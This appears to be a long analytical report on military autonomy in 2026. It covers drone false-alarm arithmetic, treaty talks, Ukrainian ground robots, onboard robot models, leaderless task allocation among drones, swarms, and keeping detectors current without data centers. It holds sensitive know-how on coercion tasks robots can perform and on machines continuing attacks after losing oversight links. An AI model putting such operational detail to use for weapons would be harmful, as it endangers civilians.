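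Limiting the area where a drone operates can greatly reduce the danger to civilians, but it can't make up for a poor detector. Suppose a drone has a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per civilian vehicle. If its commander restricts it to abandoned farmland where it will pass only ten such vehicles, it has about a 0.5% chance of flagging at least one as a target, compared with 14% if it passed 300 in a city. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance would be about 10% even on the farmland.

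Geographic limits also depend on an accurate estimate of the drone's position. A drone that has drifted 500 m without satellite navigation may search a village while its software places it over a field. A time limit is more dependable, since an onboard clock needs no outside signal.

Limits don't help if the person who sets them doesn't care about civilians. According to Kokhanovskyy, each of his drones was limited to an area, but within that area "everything it sees will be killed". The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia apparently had limits on both area and class of target, and the people who programmed them chose a gas station. Requiring such limits would restrain a commander who wanted to obey the law and might help prosecutors afterwards, but it wouldn't physically stop anyone else.

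Responsibility can also be hard to assign. Small Wars Journal names the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state as candidates. It adds that an attack without a link may leave no operator's log or video, so investigators would struggle to check what happened. The Zaporizhzhia case partly contradicts this, because the unencrypted computers gave investigators images and code that they would never have found on an ordinary FPV drone, whose video goes back to the attacker. Investigators may not get such evidence in future, because developers have good reason to encrypt their software, and Ukrainian companies already do so to stop Russia from copying it.

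If a force lost its central data centers, drones already in the air that could not be recalled would still complete their missions, and crews could launch more for as long as they had stocks and knew where to send them. But if the data centers had also been the only means of supervising the drones, even the force's own leaders might be unable to stop attacks in progress.

### What a 25% error rate would mean

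Molfar Intelligence Institute argues that even if Russia's algorithms are wrong 25% of the time, the number of drones fully makes up for the errors. It is describing the military logic behind cheap autonomous weapons, not defending it.

An attacker who wants to destroy one target and doesn't care what else gets hit can make up for individual failures by sending more drones. If each drone has an independent 75% chance of success, two drones have a 94% chance that at least one succeeds, and three have a 98% chance. In practice the chances would be lower, because drones with the same software tend to make the same mistakes, and a decoy that fools one will probably fool the next.

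Using more drones exposes civilians to more errors. A thousand drones with a 25% error rate would make about 250 errors, however many targets the others destroyed. Some would be harmless crashes in fields, but in a city even a failed attack can kill people, as happened when the drone in Zaporizhzhia missed its target and killed three.

A single error rate for all places is also misleading, because a commander who knew only the rate from the front could badly underestimate the danger elsewhere. In the first example, about 9% of the vehicles the detector flagged at the front would be civilian, compared with 92% in the city. To lower the city figure to 25% while still finding 90% of military vehicles, the detector could flag no more than about one in every 3,300 civilian vehicles.

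These errors are therefore a strong reason to restrict the weapons, but they do little to ensure that no one will use them. A force willing to accept the civilian deaths could keep attacking with inaccurate software, and its supply of drones would probably limit its attacks before the error rate did.

### The UN conference of November 2026

Countries have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon through separate agreements called protocols. Supporters of a new protocol want binding rules on human control. Opponents argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. According to Small Wars Journal, the United States, China and Russia also want to keep their flexibility and military advantage.

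Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed that countries begin negotiations and complete a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks a year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A group of seven countries had wanted a draft a year earlier. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states supported a legally binding agreement midway through the conference.

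That wasn't enough, because the convention's members decide by consensus. Opposition from the United States and Russia kept the conference from agreeing to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 20 November the conference instead told its expert group to keep drafting rules until 2028. It left the group to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) ("No agreement to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons; drafting continues to 2028"). A new protocol under the convention is therefore unlikely before 2028, and it would bind only the countries that joined it.

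## Ground robots that carry their own models

Drones can attack people from above, but searching a house, guarding a gate or arresting someone takes people or machines on the ground. Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, but people still steer most of them remotely. Robots with far more capable onboard models already fold towels and make beds without an operator, but they work in homes and laboratories rather than in combat.

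### Why the ground is harder than the air

A drone above the treetops flies through mostly empty space, while a ground robot has to keep judging whether it can cross the ground ahead. Grass can hide a hole, and soft mud may look the same as firm mud to a camera.

A ground robot's low viewpoint makes this worse. If a drone 100 m up carries a camera with a 90-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide, a ditch one metre wide is about three pixels across. The same camera on a robot, one metre above the ground, sees the ditch almost edge-on, so from 20 m away it covers less than one pixel. At 5 m the ditch covers about 11 pixels, but a robot driving at 2 m/s then has only 2.5 seconds to react.

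Small risks also add up over a long route. A robot with a 99.9% chance of safely crossing each ten metres would have only about a 30% chance of completing 12 km.

A ground robot can stop when its software's confidence is low, whereas most drones have to keep flying. An operator can take over if the data link works. Without a link, the stopped robot may be an easy target in the open, block the road, or strand a wounded soldier it is carrying.

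Indoors, the robot also has to touch things. To open a door, it must find and turn the handle, work out whether to push or pull, and move out of the door's way without losing its grip. The contact force is roughly the stiffness of the contact multiplied by the position error. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, an error of one centimetre produces 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kg. That could hurt someone, whereas a drone can usually be a metre off course without harm.

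Legged robots can climb stairs that stop many wheeled robots, but a two-legged robot has to keep its balance. If its centre of mass is one metre above the ground, a lean of one degree grows to about 11 degrees within a second unless the robot corrects it. This is a strong reason to run the balancing software on the robot even when a fast connection is available.

### What ground robots do in Ukraine

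Ukraine's ground robots are used mostly for transport. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports more than 100,000 missions between the start of the year and 20 August. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of tasks were deliveries or evacuations, and only 2% were combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later.

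These trips are slow. In March 2026 a robot called Bizon travelled about 12 km each way near Pokrovsk to fetch a wounded soldier. The round trip took 12 hours, an average of 2 km/h. A drone flying at 20 m/s would cover the same distance in 20 minutes. An FPV drone hit the Bizon, which briefly lost contact with its operators, but the soldier survived.

One Ukrainian officer said ground robots failed to reach their destination four times out of five in some conditions, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. After one evacuation, an operator told CEPA, a think tank in Washington, that 95 of 100 such missions would fail. Both are estimates for difficult routes, not measured averages.

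An army can accept such losses if it has enough robots. Bidochko describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back after a 64 km mission. If each robot independently had a one-in-five chance of getting through, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of seven would succeed.

Most of these vehicles still need a constant control link, according to *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine*, which RAND, an American research organisation, published in April 2026. Jamming, weather and terrain can interrupt a radio link, and a blast can cut a fibre-optic cable. Crews also use Starlink, but CEPA reports that trees interfere with it and that heavy jamming can cut it off, because the terminal needs GPS to find its satellites. The operators in CEPA's report keep several other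 links as backups. A robot steered this way would stop if it lost all its links, but the loss of a distant data center would hardly affect it.

Ground robots have begun to drive themselves. CSIS found in early 2025 that Ukrainian companies had barely explored autonomous navigation on the ground. In November 2026, a Ukrainian National Guard unit's robot drove almost 20 km with nobody steering (Mukhina 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). The troops had scanned the route beforehand, and the crew watched for mines and Russian drones during the drive. This is good evidence that a robot can follow a prepared route by itself, but much weaker evidence that it could cross unfamiliar ground or cope alone with a crater made after the scan.

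Armed robots have gone further into combat, but with people in control. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot attacked targets. Bidochko describes its weapon as remotely operated with AI-assisted targeting, so the mission isn't evidence that the robot could choose targets by itself.

### The attack near Lyptsi

In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade used only machines to attack a fortified Russian position near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) reconstructs the attack from interviews with the brigade's officers. The commander gave the units a week to prepare, and they rehearsed three times.

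The force launched about 30 drones, including ground robots armed with machine guns or carrying explosives, FPV drones, and larger drones that dropped munitions. Other drones monitored the battlefield. Each machine had its own pilot, and the pilots worked from different places using a shared video feed. Fewer than 100 soldiers took part, including planners and support staff, or at most about three per drone launched.

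The attack lasted one or two hours. Jamming brought down none of the drones, and Russian FPV drones failed to hit them. One ground robot got stuck in the mud, and the Ukrainians recovered it later. Infantry then secured the position, which Ukraine still held in February 2025.

CSIS calls the operation fully unmanned, which is accurate for the assault but not for taking the position, and notes that people operated the robots remotely. The attack therefore showed that machines could replace soldiers in the most dangerous part of an assault, as long as their links worked. The officers had good reason to present it favourably, but they also admitted they had expected it to fail.

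A larger attempt in autumn 2026 went worse. Ukraine sent 28 armed robots towards Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones stopped them, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). Axe expects the defeat to matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots. More robots would help if some got through each time, but not if the defenders had enough cheap drones to stop them all.

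### From camera images to movement

Many industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. A vision-language-action model instead computes motor commands from camera images, an instruction in words and the positions of the robot's joints. The robot moves slightly, takes new pictures and runs the model again.

Developers often train these models to imitate people. *Helix* describes how the American company Figure trained a model for its humanoid robots on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating robots remotely. A second AI model processed each clip and generated an instruction that could have led to the movements in it. Training then adjusted the robot model's parameters to reduce the difference between its movements and the person's.

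The original Helix, from 2025, runs entirely on the robot and uses two models. A 7-billion-parameter model interprets the scene and the instruction 7–9 times a second. It passes a list of numbers to an 80-million-parameter model, which controls the upper body 200 times a second. The small model makes more than 20 adjustments for each update from the large one, so the hands can keep moving while the large model works.

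Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the addition of a third model, with 10 million parameters, that runs a thousand times a second to keep the robot balanced. Figure trained it in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. In a four-minute video from January 2026, a robot walks around a kitchen and unloads and reloads a dishwasher, performing 61 actions without human help. The video shows that the robot can do the task, but not how often it succeeds. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that this three-model version also runs entirely on the robot.

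### How well the onboard models work

*Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) introduced a Google DeepMind model that controls two-armed robots without a network connection, and compared it with a larger model. The onboard model could unzip bags and fold clothes.

In tests with unfamiliar scenes, instructions and movements, the onboard model succeeded about 52–74% of the time, compared with 60–75% for the company's larger model and 11–36% for the best earlier onboard model. The developers then trained it further on seven difficult tasks, such as zipping up a lunchbox, with fewer than 100 examples. After this training, the model succeeded about 68% of the time, compared with 80% for the larger model.

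The successor probably adapts better to new machines, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports success rates of 53.3% and 75.6% on two types of robot that were new to the model, compared with 6.7% and 33.3% for the first version. It doesn't give the number of attempts. The 53.3% and 6.7% figures would fit 15 attempts per model, with eight successes for the new model and one for the old. In that case, the new model's true rate on that robot could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%.

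Google DeepMind warns that the onboard model has trouble with tasks unlike those in its training and with robots that have many joints. The company tested it mainly on stationary two-armed robots. A larger model controls the whole body of a humanoid (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). A third model plans tasks that last several minutes. It is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the company's general-purpose models (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). A robot with only the onboard model could fold a dress when told to, but it would need a person or another model to break a long job into steps.

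In September 2026, Figure ran a harder test of unfamiliar surroundings, renting 30 homes near San Francisco and having robots with a new model, Helix 2.5, tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) ("Figure sends robots empty-handed into strangers' homes for the first time"). The previous version needed training data from the place it would work in.

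To pass the tidying test, a robot had to put away all 13–15 toys, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* ("Figure rented 30 homes and tested its robots' housework in each"). A trial also failed if a person had to step in for safety. Figure had already trained the model on all three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new.

Most of the improvement came from training on recordings of human behaviour. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that a model trained on the same data for the three chores, but without those recordings, succeeded only 9% of the time. If Helix 2.5 runs on board like its predecessors, robots can now do some household work in unfamiliar places without a data link, though unreliably. At a 56% success rate per chore, a robot would complete three chores in a row about 18% of the time if the results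 were independent.

Commercial robots often work under easier conditions or with human help. During a ten-month trial at a BMW factory in 2025, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts, but BMW added safety barriers and improved the factory's 5G coverage. The company 1X offers remote human supervision for tasks too hard for its home robot. Neither case is evidence that a robot could do the same work after losing its connections.

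### Which tasks of coercion robots can do

A force that wanted to control a population would need to do more than attack it. The evidence differs greatly from task to task.

| Task | Shown with onboard autonomy | Shown only with an operator, a connection or soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Striking | Drones finishing attacks on chosen targets, and probably choosing some targets | Ground robots attacking with machine guns |
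| Watching | Detecting vehicles and people in video | Combining reports from many machines into a shared picture |
| Guarding | Detecting someone who approaches | Deciding who may pass and when to use force |
| Searching | Finding and collecting toys in unfamiliar homes | Clearing trenches and buildings |
| Detaining | No public example found | Taking and holding prisoners |
| Holding ground | No public example found | Keeping a position for days or weeks |

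Striking is the most advanced autonomous task partly because a one-way drone has to reach its target only once. The lack of ground robots that fire by themselves may also reflect policy. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine deliberately limits their autonomy because civilians remain in contested areas. A force without that restraint could connect an onboard detector to a gun, though false alarms would be its main problem.

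A guard robot that loses its data link can still watch for intruders and record them, but it can't warn anyone far away. It could act on its own detections, but most people who approach a guarded place are harmless. If 1,000 people pass an armed robot each day and it wrongly treats 0.1% of them as attackers, it will attack one innocent person a day on average. A human guard can ask an unfamiliar person what they want before deciding whether to use force.

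Figure's household tests are the closest published evidence on how robots search, but they differ greatly from a police search. The robots collected toys in homes where nobody was hiding anything or resisting. A search for a weapon or a person may require opening locked doors and emptying cupboards while someone interferes. The Lowy Institute reports that soldiers still clear trenches and buildings in Ukraine.

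Detaining someone is harder still, because the robot would have to recognise that the person had surrendered, hold them without serious injury and respond if they struggled or fell ill. A captured Russian soldier quoted by CSIS said he had seen only drones until he surrendered, when he saw Ukrainian soldiers. The drones may have frightened him into surrendering, but it still took soldiers to capture him. Commercial developers are mostly trying to keep robots at a safe distance from people. Google DeepMind's planning model, for example, is meant to stop a robot if someone comes too close. A military developer could remove that safeguard, but this wouldn't give the robot the skill to restrain a person safely.

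A robot can hold ground for a while if it only has to stop people from crossing it. Small Wars Journal describes one ground robot, of a type costing $10,000–30,000, that held terrain that would otherwise have needed infantry. Battery life and ammunition limit how long such a robot can stay. To hold a town, an occupier has to block its roads, find hidden opponents and deal with the people who live there.

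A force could partly replace detention with threats. If residents expected a drone to attack anyone outdoors, many would stay inside without a robot touching them. But the force would still need people on the ground to find someone in hiding or make residents go to work, and those people could refuse to cooperate.

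## Coordinating many machines without a central computer

If ten drones each choose one of ten vehicles at random, they will leave three or four vehicles untouched on average, because several drones will choose the same one. If all ten choose the vehicle easiest to see, they will leave nine untouched. Armies divide targets using commanders, radios and, increasingly, software on distant servers. A force of capable machines could therefore lose much of its effectiveness if it lost those servers, even if every machine still worked.

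### What a command system adds

Knowing the result of each attack can save even more drones than dividing the targets. Suppose each drone has a 50% chance of destroying its target. A force that can't see the results must send five drones for a 97% chance of success. If it could see them, it could send drones one at a time and stop after a hit, using only about two on average.

Ukraine's Delta system supplies such reports. Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, describe an attack directed from an underground command post. When the screens showed a Russian soldier running along a tree line, a duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, which placed a marker on a digital map that nearby units could see. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.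 The shared map, the video and the quick change of plan did not depend on any onboard model.

Delta is a shared map that grew out of Ukrainian volunteers' trials of reconnaissance drones in 2014. The volunteers created it because their reports reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, often after the target had gone. The defence ministry took it over in 2023. By late 2024, soldiers were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*. Drone crews also used Delta to schedule around 106,000 missions a month, partly to avoid jamming one another.

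The system also keeps a history of each target. An officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the entry for a Russian howitzer, which listed when the gun was first seen, how often Ukrainian units had attacked it and which ones. Crews can use this history to avoid wasting a drone on a gun that is already out of action.

A battalion chief of staff said that the time between reporting a position and firing the first artillery round had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. A soldier walking at 5 km/h covers about 1.7 km in 20 minutes, but only about 250–400 m in three to five. This is one officer's estimate, but it compares the same kind of attack before and after.

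The US Army secretary told the Senate in May 2026 that Delta connects "every single drone, every sensor and every shooting platform". That is probably an exaggeration. CSIS found that Delta was not fully integrated with Kropyva, another of the Ukrainian military's three most-used combat systems, although the connection may have improved since. The American equivalent, Palantir's Maven Smart System, has a similar problem. The sensor systems it is meant to connect have their own data standards and security rules (Real Clear Defense, 2026).

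Russia announced its equivalent, Svod, in August 2025. An earlier Russian system had unreliable data links and little resistance to jamming, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. In November 2026 the state news agency RIA Novosti reported a deputy defence minister's statement that all six Russian force groupings in the war had used Svod to some extent in September, which would be true even if only a few units in each had used it. C2COE, a NATO-accredited centre that studies command and control, compares Svod's purpose to Delta's but says Svod seems mainly to filter data and rank targets.

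Some Russian units use a simpler system, Glaz/Groza. A drone operator marks a target on the screen, and a program on a laptop or tablet plots it on a map and calculates how the artillery should aim. CSIS says this cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. The calculation runs on the crew's own device, so that step doesn't need a distant server.

### When the larger system fails

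Marina Miron, who studies military AI at King's College London, argues that the AI inside a drone matters less than the system around it. In an Al Jazeera article that also appeared in Dominican Republic Post as *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), she describes a drone that detects something and sends the information to software with a live map. The software then notifies the closest artillery unit. If the software fails, the drone may still detect the target, but the artillery crew won't receive the information.

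Delta stores and processes its data on servers in other countries. This protects the servers from Russian missiles, but front-line users need an internet connection, usually through Starlink, to reach them. If the connection failed everywhere, units would stop receiving each other's new sightings, and crews would no longer see which targets others had attacked or which frequencies others planned to use. Pilots would still control their drones over separate links, and soldiers could return to radio calls, so at first the army would be slower but still able to fight.

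Russian units lost access to a remote service they used for command when the Russian authorities banned Discord, an American chat platform built for gamers, in 2024. The units had been using it to share drone video and coordinate attacks. CSIS says the ban abruptly disrupted this improvised coordination, but many units got back onto Discord through virtual private networks. This worked because Discord's servers were still running, and it would not have restored access if the data center had been destroyed.

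Miron's argument is strongest for moving targets. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia apparently had no contact with any command system after launch, and didn't need any because its target, a gas station, was fixed. A force attacking only known places in a city would lose much less from a command system failure than one fighting a mobile army.

### Four ways to coordinate machines

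| Arrangement | What it needs | What it can do without the data centers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed orders before launch | Good information in advance | Carry out the orders already loaded | The situation changes after launch |
| Direct links between machines | Working radios and compatible software | Divide a task and take over from lost machines | Jamming, distance or too much radio traffic |
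| Local server near the force | Power, stored models and maps, links to the machines | Make new plans for the machines it can reach | Someone destroys it or jams its links, or its information goes out of date |
| Distant data center | Power, staff and a long-distance connection | Nothing, if it was among those lost | The site, the connection or the service stops working |

A real force would probably combine several of these methods. A data center might plan a week's operations, a local server might assign the day's missions, and the machines might divide each mission among themselves. If the force lost the data center, it would lose its longest-term planning first, and the effects might not show for days.

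Machines following fixed orders don't need to communicate, so jamming can't interfere with those orders, but the machines also can't respond to one another's results. About six drones without antennas flew together in the Zaporizhzhia attack. If one had destroyed the target, the others couldn't have learned of it by radio and could at best have seen the damage with their own cameras.

### Dividing a task without a leader

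Machines with direct links can divide work among themselves, which engineers call distributed task allocation. Suppose four drones are searching 8 km² of moorland for a lost hiker. Each takes 2 km² and searches 0.1 km² a minute, so they should finish in 20 minutes. Once a minute, each drone broadcasts which ground it has covered. After ten minutes, one drone fails with half of its area unsearched.

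When one of four drones stops sending messages, the software on the other three treats it as lost and divides its unsearched ground into strips. Each drone broadcasts how many extra minutes it would need to search each strip. The drone with the lowest figure for a strip takes it, then raises its figures for the remaining strips because it now has more to do. All three apply the same rule to the same numbers, so they reach the same division without a leader.

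The drones finish a little over three minutes late, plus the time spent flying between strips. With fixed orders, an eighth of the moor would have gone unsearched. This method is a simple kind of auction that assigns one strip at a time without looking ahead. A central computer might divide the strips slightly better, but the search would then depend on that computer and its links.

Without the lost drone's minute-by-minute progress reports, the others would have had to search all 2 km² of its area, which would have taken almost seven extra minutes.

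The method works only within the task the drones already have. If the hiker walks home, the drones will keep searching an empty moor until someone tells them to stop or their batteries run low.

### How separated groups come to disagree

Now suppose all four drones are working, but a hill blocks the radio signals between two on the west side and two on the east. Each pair stops receiving signals from the other, treats it as lost and takes over its ground, so both pairs search the whole moor. Then a western drone finds the hiker, and the western pair stops. Although every drone has followed its rules correctly, the eastern pair keeps searching because the hiker is still missing on its map.

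When the pairs regain contact, they can easily combine their lists of searched ground. Conflicting sightings are harder to reconcile. One pair may have recorded the hiker at a bridge at 12:10, and the other someone at a hut at 12:15. Taking the newer report would be wrong if the person at the hut was somebody else, or if the clock on the drone that made that report was ten minutes fast.

Under the CAP theorem, while a network is split, a shared database can't both answer every request and guarantee that all its answers are consistent and up to date. Designers can allow a group to change the shared plan only if it contains more than half the machines, but if four drones split into two pairs, neither pair has a majority, so both have to wait to change it.

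An armed force faces the same choice with much worse consequences. Separated groups stop being useful if they wait, but may rely on outdated information if they act. If a friendly unit enters a village after the groups lose contact, one group's map might show it there while the other's still shows enemy troops. Delta includes a tool for identifying friendly drones, but a group that had lost contact wouldn't receive its updates. Even with working links, the command post's screens used orange to mark cases where friend and foe were hard to tell apart.

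### Swarms and mass launches

A swarm is a group of machines that adjust to one another's actions, as the search drones did, but news reports often use the word for any large number of drones launched together. In early 2025 CSIS found that swarming in Ukraine was still limited to small experiments.

Later that year, Ukrainian soldiers described regularly using software from the company Swarmer in combat. To Vima's *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes a typical mission in which one reconnaissance drone and two bombers attack a trench. An operator sets the search area and gives the command to engage. The reconnaissance drone maps a route, and the software determines which drone drops its bombs and when. Three people run the mission instead of nine.

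One Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, the Ukrainian outlet Mezha reported. Other units had used it with up to eight, and tests had involved up to 25. Swarmer was preparing a test with 100.

| Event | Machines | Did they adjust to one another? |
|---|---|---|
| Swarmer's usual combat missions, 2025 | 3 | Yes, in timing and in which drone attacked |
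| Swarmer's largest combat missions, 2025 | 8 | Yes, according to the accounts of its users |
| Swedish demonstration, January 2025 | 10 | They flew in formation and relayed video |
| Swarmer's tests, 2025 | 25 | Probably, since they tested the same software |
| Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | 117, by Ukraine's count | No, each drone had its own pilot |
| Light show in Sydney, May 2026 | about 1,000 | Probably not |

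The largest groups in the table are mass launches. The Swedish demonstration described in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) was a promotional video, not a test under jamming. Light shows usually follow flight paths loaded in advance. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (Mejias and Roberts, 2026) reports that almost 90 drones in a Sydney show fell into the harbour, and that organisers or commentators blamed radio interference. If those drones also had preset paths, the case shows that interference can make a machine fail even when it needs no new orders.

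More recent demonstrations are harder to classify. On 12 November 2026, drones launched from a US Army ground robot in Germany struck a target autonomously, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle* (2026). *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) describes the strikes as coordinated, but drones can coordinate strikes by following a timetable, so the description doesn't establish that these drones adjusted to one another.

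China showed its Atlas system on state television in March 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* that even a Chinese state company promoting swarm technology warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat.

Radio traffic is one reason real swarms are still small. If every drone sends a separate message to every other drone, three drones send six messages per round, eight send 56, 25 send 600 and 100 send 9,900. Broadcasting reduces this to one message per drone, but the drones still share the same frequencies, and distant drones need others to relay their messages. Early Swarmer missions overloaded their networks, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*.

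Short links between drones are harder to jam than long links to a pilot. With identical transmitters in open air, a signal from a drone 50 m away is 10,000 times as strong as one from a pilot 5 km away. But a group that flies close enough to a powerful jammer can still lose its short links.

For now, the evidence supports small groups of machines carrying out a task that a person has set. In *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, a newsletter from May 2026, Kryzhanivska reported clear progress on swarms but found nobody willing to predict when they would fully arrive. Losing a data center would probably not stop a three-drone mission already under way, but a person would still have to tell the drones which trench to attack next.

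### Could a local server do the planning?

A local server could supply such orders if its model were capable enough. Based on the earlier memory figures, a server that fits in a large vehicle can hold an open-weight language model with a trillion parameters. It should also be fast enough to plan where to send drones over the next few hours, since a 2,000-token plan would take 40 seconds even at 50 tokens a second.

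There is good evidence that armies can run language models on their own computers, but much less evidence that the models plan well. CSIS reports that Russian developers adapt open-weight models such as Qwen, Mistral and Llama for military use and run them on local, tightly controlled systems. However, Russian specialists rated their military's language technology at 1–3 on a nine-point readiness scale, and image recognition at 6–9. CSIS found no certified military language systems in operational use.

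The first uses may be modest, such as drafting planning documents. Russian commanders spend more than 55% of their planning time preparing, presenting and approving documents, according to research that CSIS cites. A model that drafted them would save a lot of time without choosing targets, but success at this task would be weak evidence that the model could run a campaign.

Ukraine has moved closer to using a model for planning. Its defence ministry has built SPECTR, a chatbot that connects to Delta and other software and answers questions. In August 2026 Méheut and Konovalova reported that commanders would soon be able to test it when planning attacks. A successful test would show that a model can help staff who have Delta's current data, but it would be weaker evidence that a model can work alone with an old copy.

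Old data may be a bigger problem than a weaker model. If Delta still receives about 20,000 objects a day, a local server's copy would be missing that many after one day without updates. Many would concern distant parts of the front, and local drones could supply some of the missing information. But the copy wouldn't show enemy reserves approaching from an area that the local drones didn't cover.

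A fair test would give a local and a remote model the same planning tasks, first with identical information and then with the local model's map several days old. This would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the missing data. The results would also depend on the commanders, who Miron says "often do as AI suggests" under pressure.

Several local servers would protect a force against the loss of any one of them, but they would also recreate the problem of the separated search drones on a larger scale. Two servers with no link between them might send drones to the same target, or one might route supply robots through an area that the other had ordered its drones to attack.

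### Old orders without new ones

A better onboard model can't make up for an order that never arrives. Suppose a commander decides at noon whether an attack should continue or stop. If no signal reaches a drone and its sensors detect the same things either way, its software has no basis for continuing in one case and stopping in the other. The software could estimate what the commander would want, but the estimate would be the same whichever decision the commander had made.

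Commanders can write some future decisions into the original orders, such as telling a robot to return after six hours or to stop if it sees a white flag. This works for events they foresee and the robot can detect. A ceasefire signed in another country might produce nothing that the robot's sensors could detect. The number of cases to plan for also grows quickly, since ten independent yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways.

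The orders also determine what a machine does when it loses its links. A machine that needs fresh permission every hour will stop within the hour, but one with permission to continue until someone cancels it will keep carrying out its last orders, because no cancellation can reach it. Commanders would probably prefer open-ended permission, so that jamming couldn't halt the force.

Few forces would lose every way of sending orders at once. A small drone returns or crashes within about 20 minutes, and the crew can load new instructions into the next one. A messenger on a motorcycle can carry a memory card 20 km in half an hour. This is slower than radio and depends on people willing to make the journey, but it is quick enough for a plan that changes once a day.

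The harder problem is who would write new orders after the center was lost. If local commanders or servers took over, each group could keep receiving orders from its own headquarters. But without a link between the groups, one might obey a ceasefire while another, which hadn't heard of it, kept attacking.

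## Retraining and updating models after data centers are lost

If a force lost its data centers, its drones would at first recognise vehicles as well as before, because their models run onboard. Their accuracy would fall only as the vehicles and their surroundings changed. With one good computer and some people to label pictures, the force could probably keep its small image models up to date, but it could not train a new frontier model.

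### Why a model goes stale

A model works best on pictures that resemble its training data. Engineers call a difference between the training data and later inputs a distribution shift. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone that has to work over a coast unlike those in its training pictures.

Camouflage is a deliberate cause of such a shift. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles and tested it on camouflaged ones. Its combined score for identifying and locating vehicles fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100. Branches and leaves lowered the score most, followed by netting. The pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicles were usually still easy to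 see, and the detector mainly struggled to tell similar types apart. The loss might be smaller if a drone only had to distinguish tanks from tractors, or larger if it was looking from a kilometre away.

*Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) tested detectors that look for drones above a city, using computer-generated scenes that were identical except for the weather. Snow raised the share of drones that the detectors missed by 15.8 percentage points and fog raised it by 12.7, while false alarms hardly changed. If detectors on attack drones behave the same way, bad weather would mostly waste drones by keeping them from finding a target, and would cause few extra attacks on the wrong target.

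A new season doesn't always make detection worse. At two real sites filmed in both summer and winter, a detector without the extra weather training missed fewer drones in winter (21%, against 31% in summer, at one site and 2.5% against 7.6% at the other). Bare trees may have made the drones easier to see.

A change of tactics can make even an accurate model useless, as Ukraine's roadside-camera team found when Russian columns stopped driving past in 2022. How quickly a model becomes outdated depends largely on the opponent. An army can change how its vehicles look within days by hanging nets on them, while fuel tanks and people walking down a street look much the same from year to year. A force that used its drones against civilians could probably keep using an old model for much longer than one fighting an army.

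### The update cycle

Updating a recognition model involves collecting new data, labelling it, retraining the model, testing it and distributing it to the machines. Published cycle times are rare. One comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for low-flying drones and missiles. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound for training, according to CSIS. The team then trains the model and updates the listening stations remotely. The week covers only data collection, and a camera system might need more or less time depending on how often the new vehicle appears.

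Collecting data from drones that work without data links is harder. An ordinary FPV drone sends back video until the link fails or the drone crashes, so most attacks produce new pictures. A one-way drone with no link destroys its recordings along with itself. A force that relied on such drones would have to get its pictures from reconnaissance drones that return.

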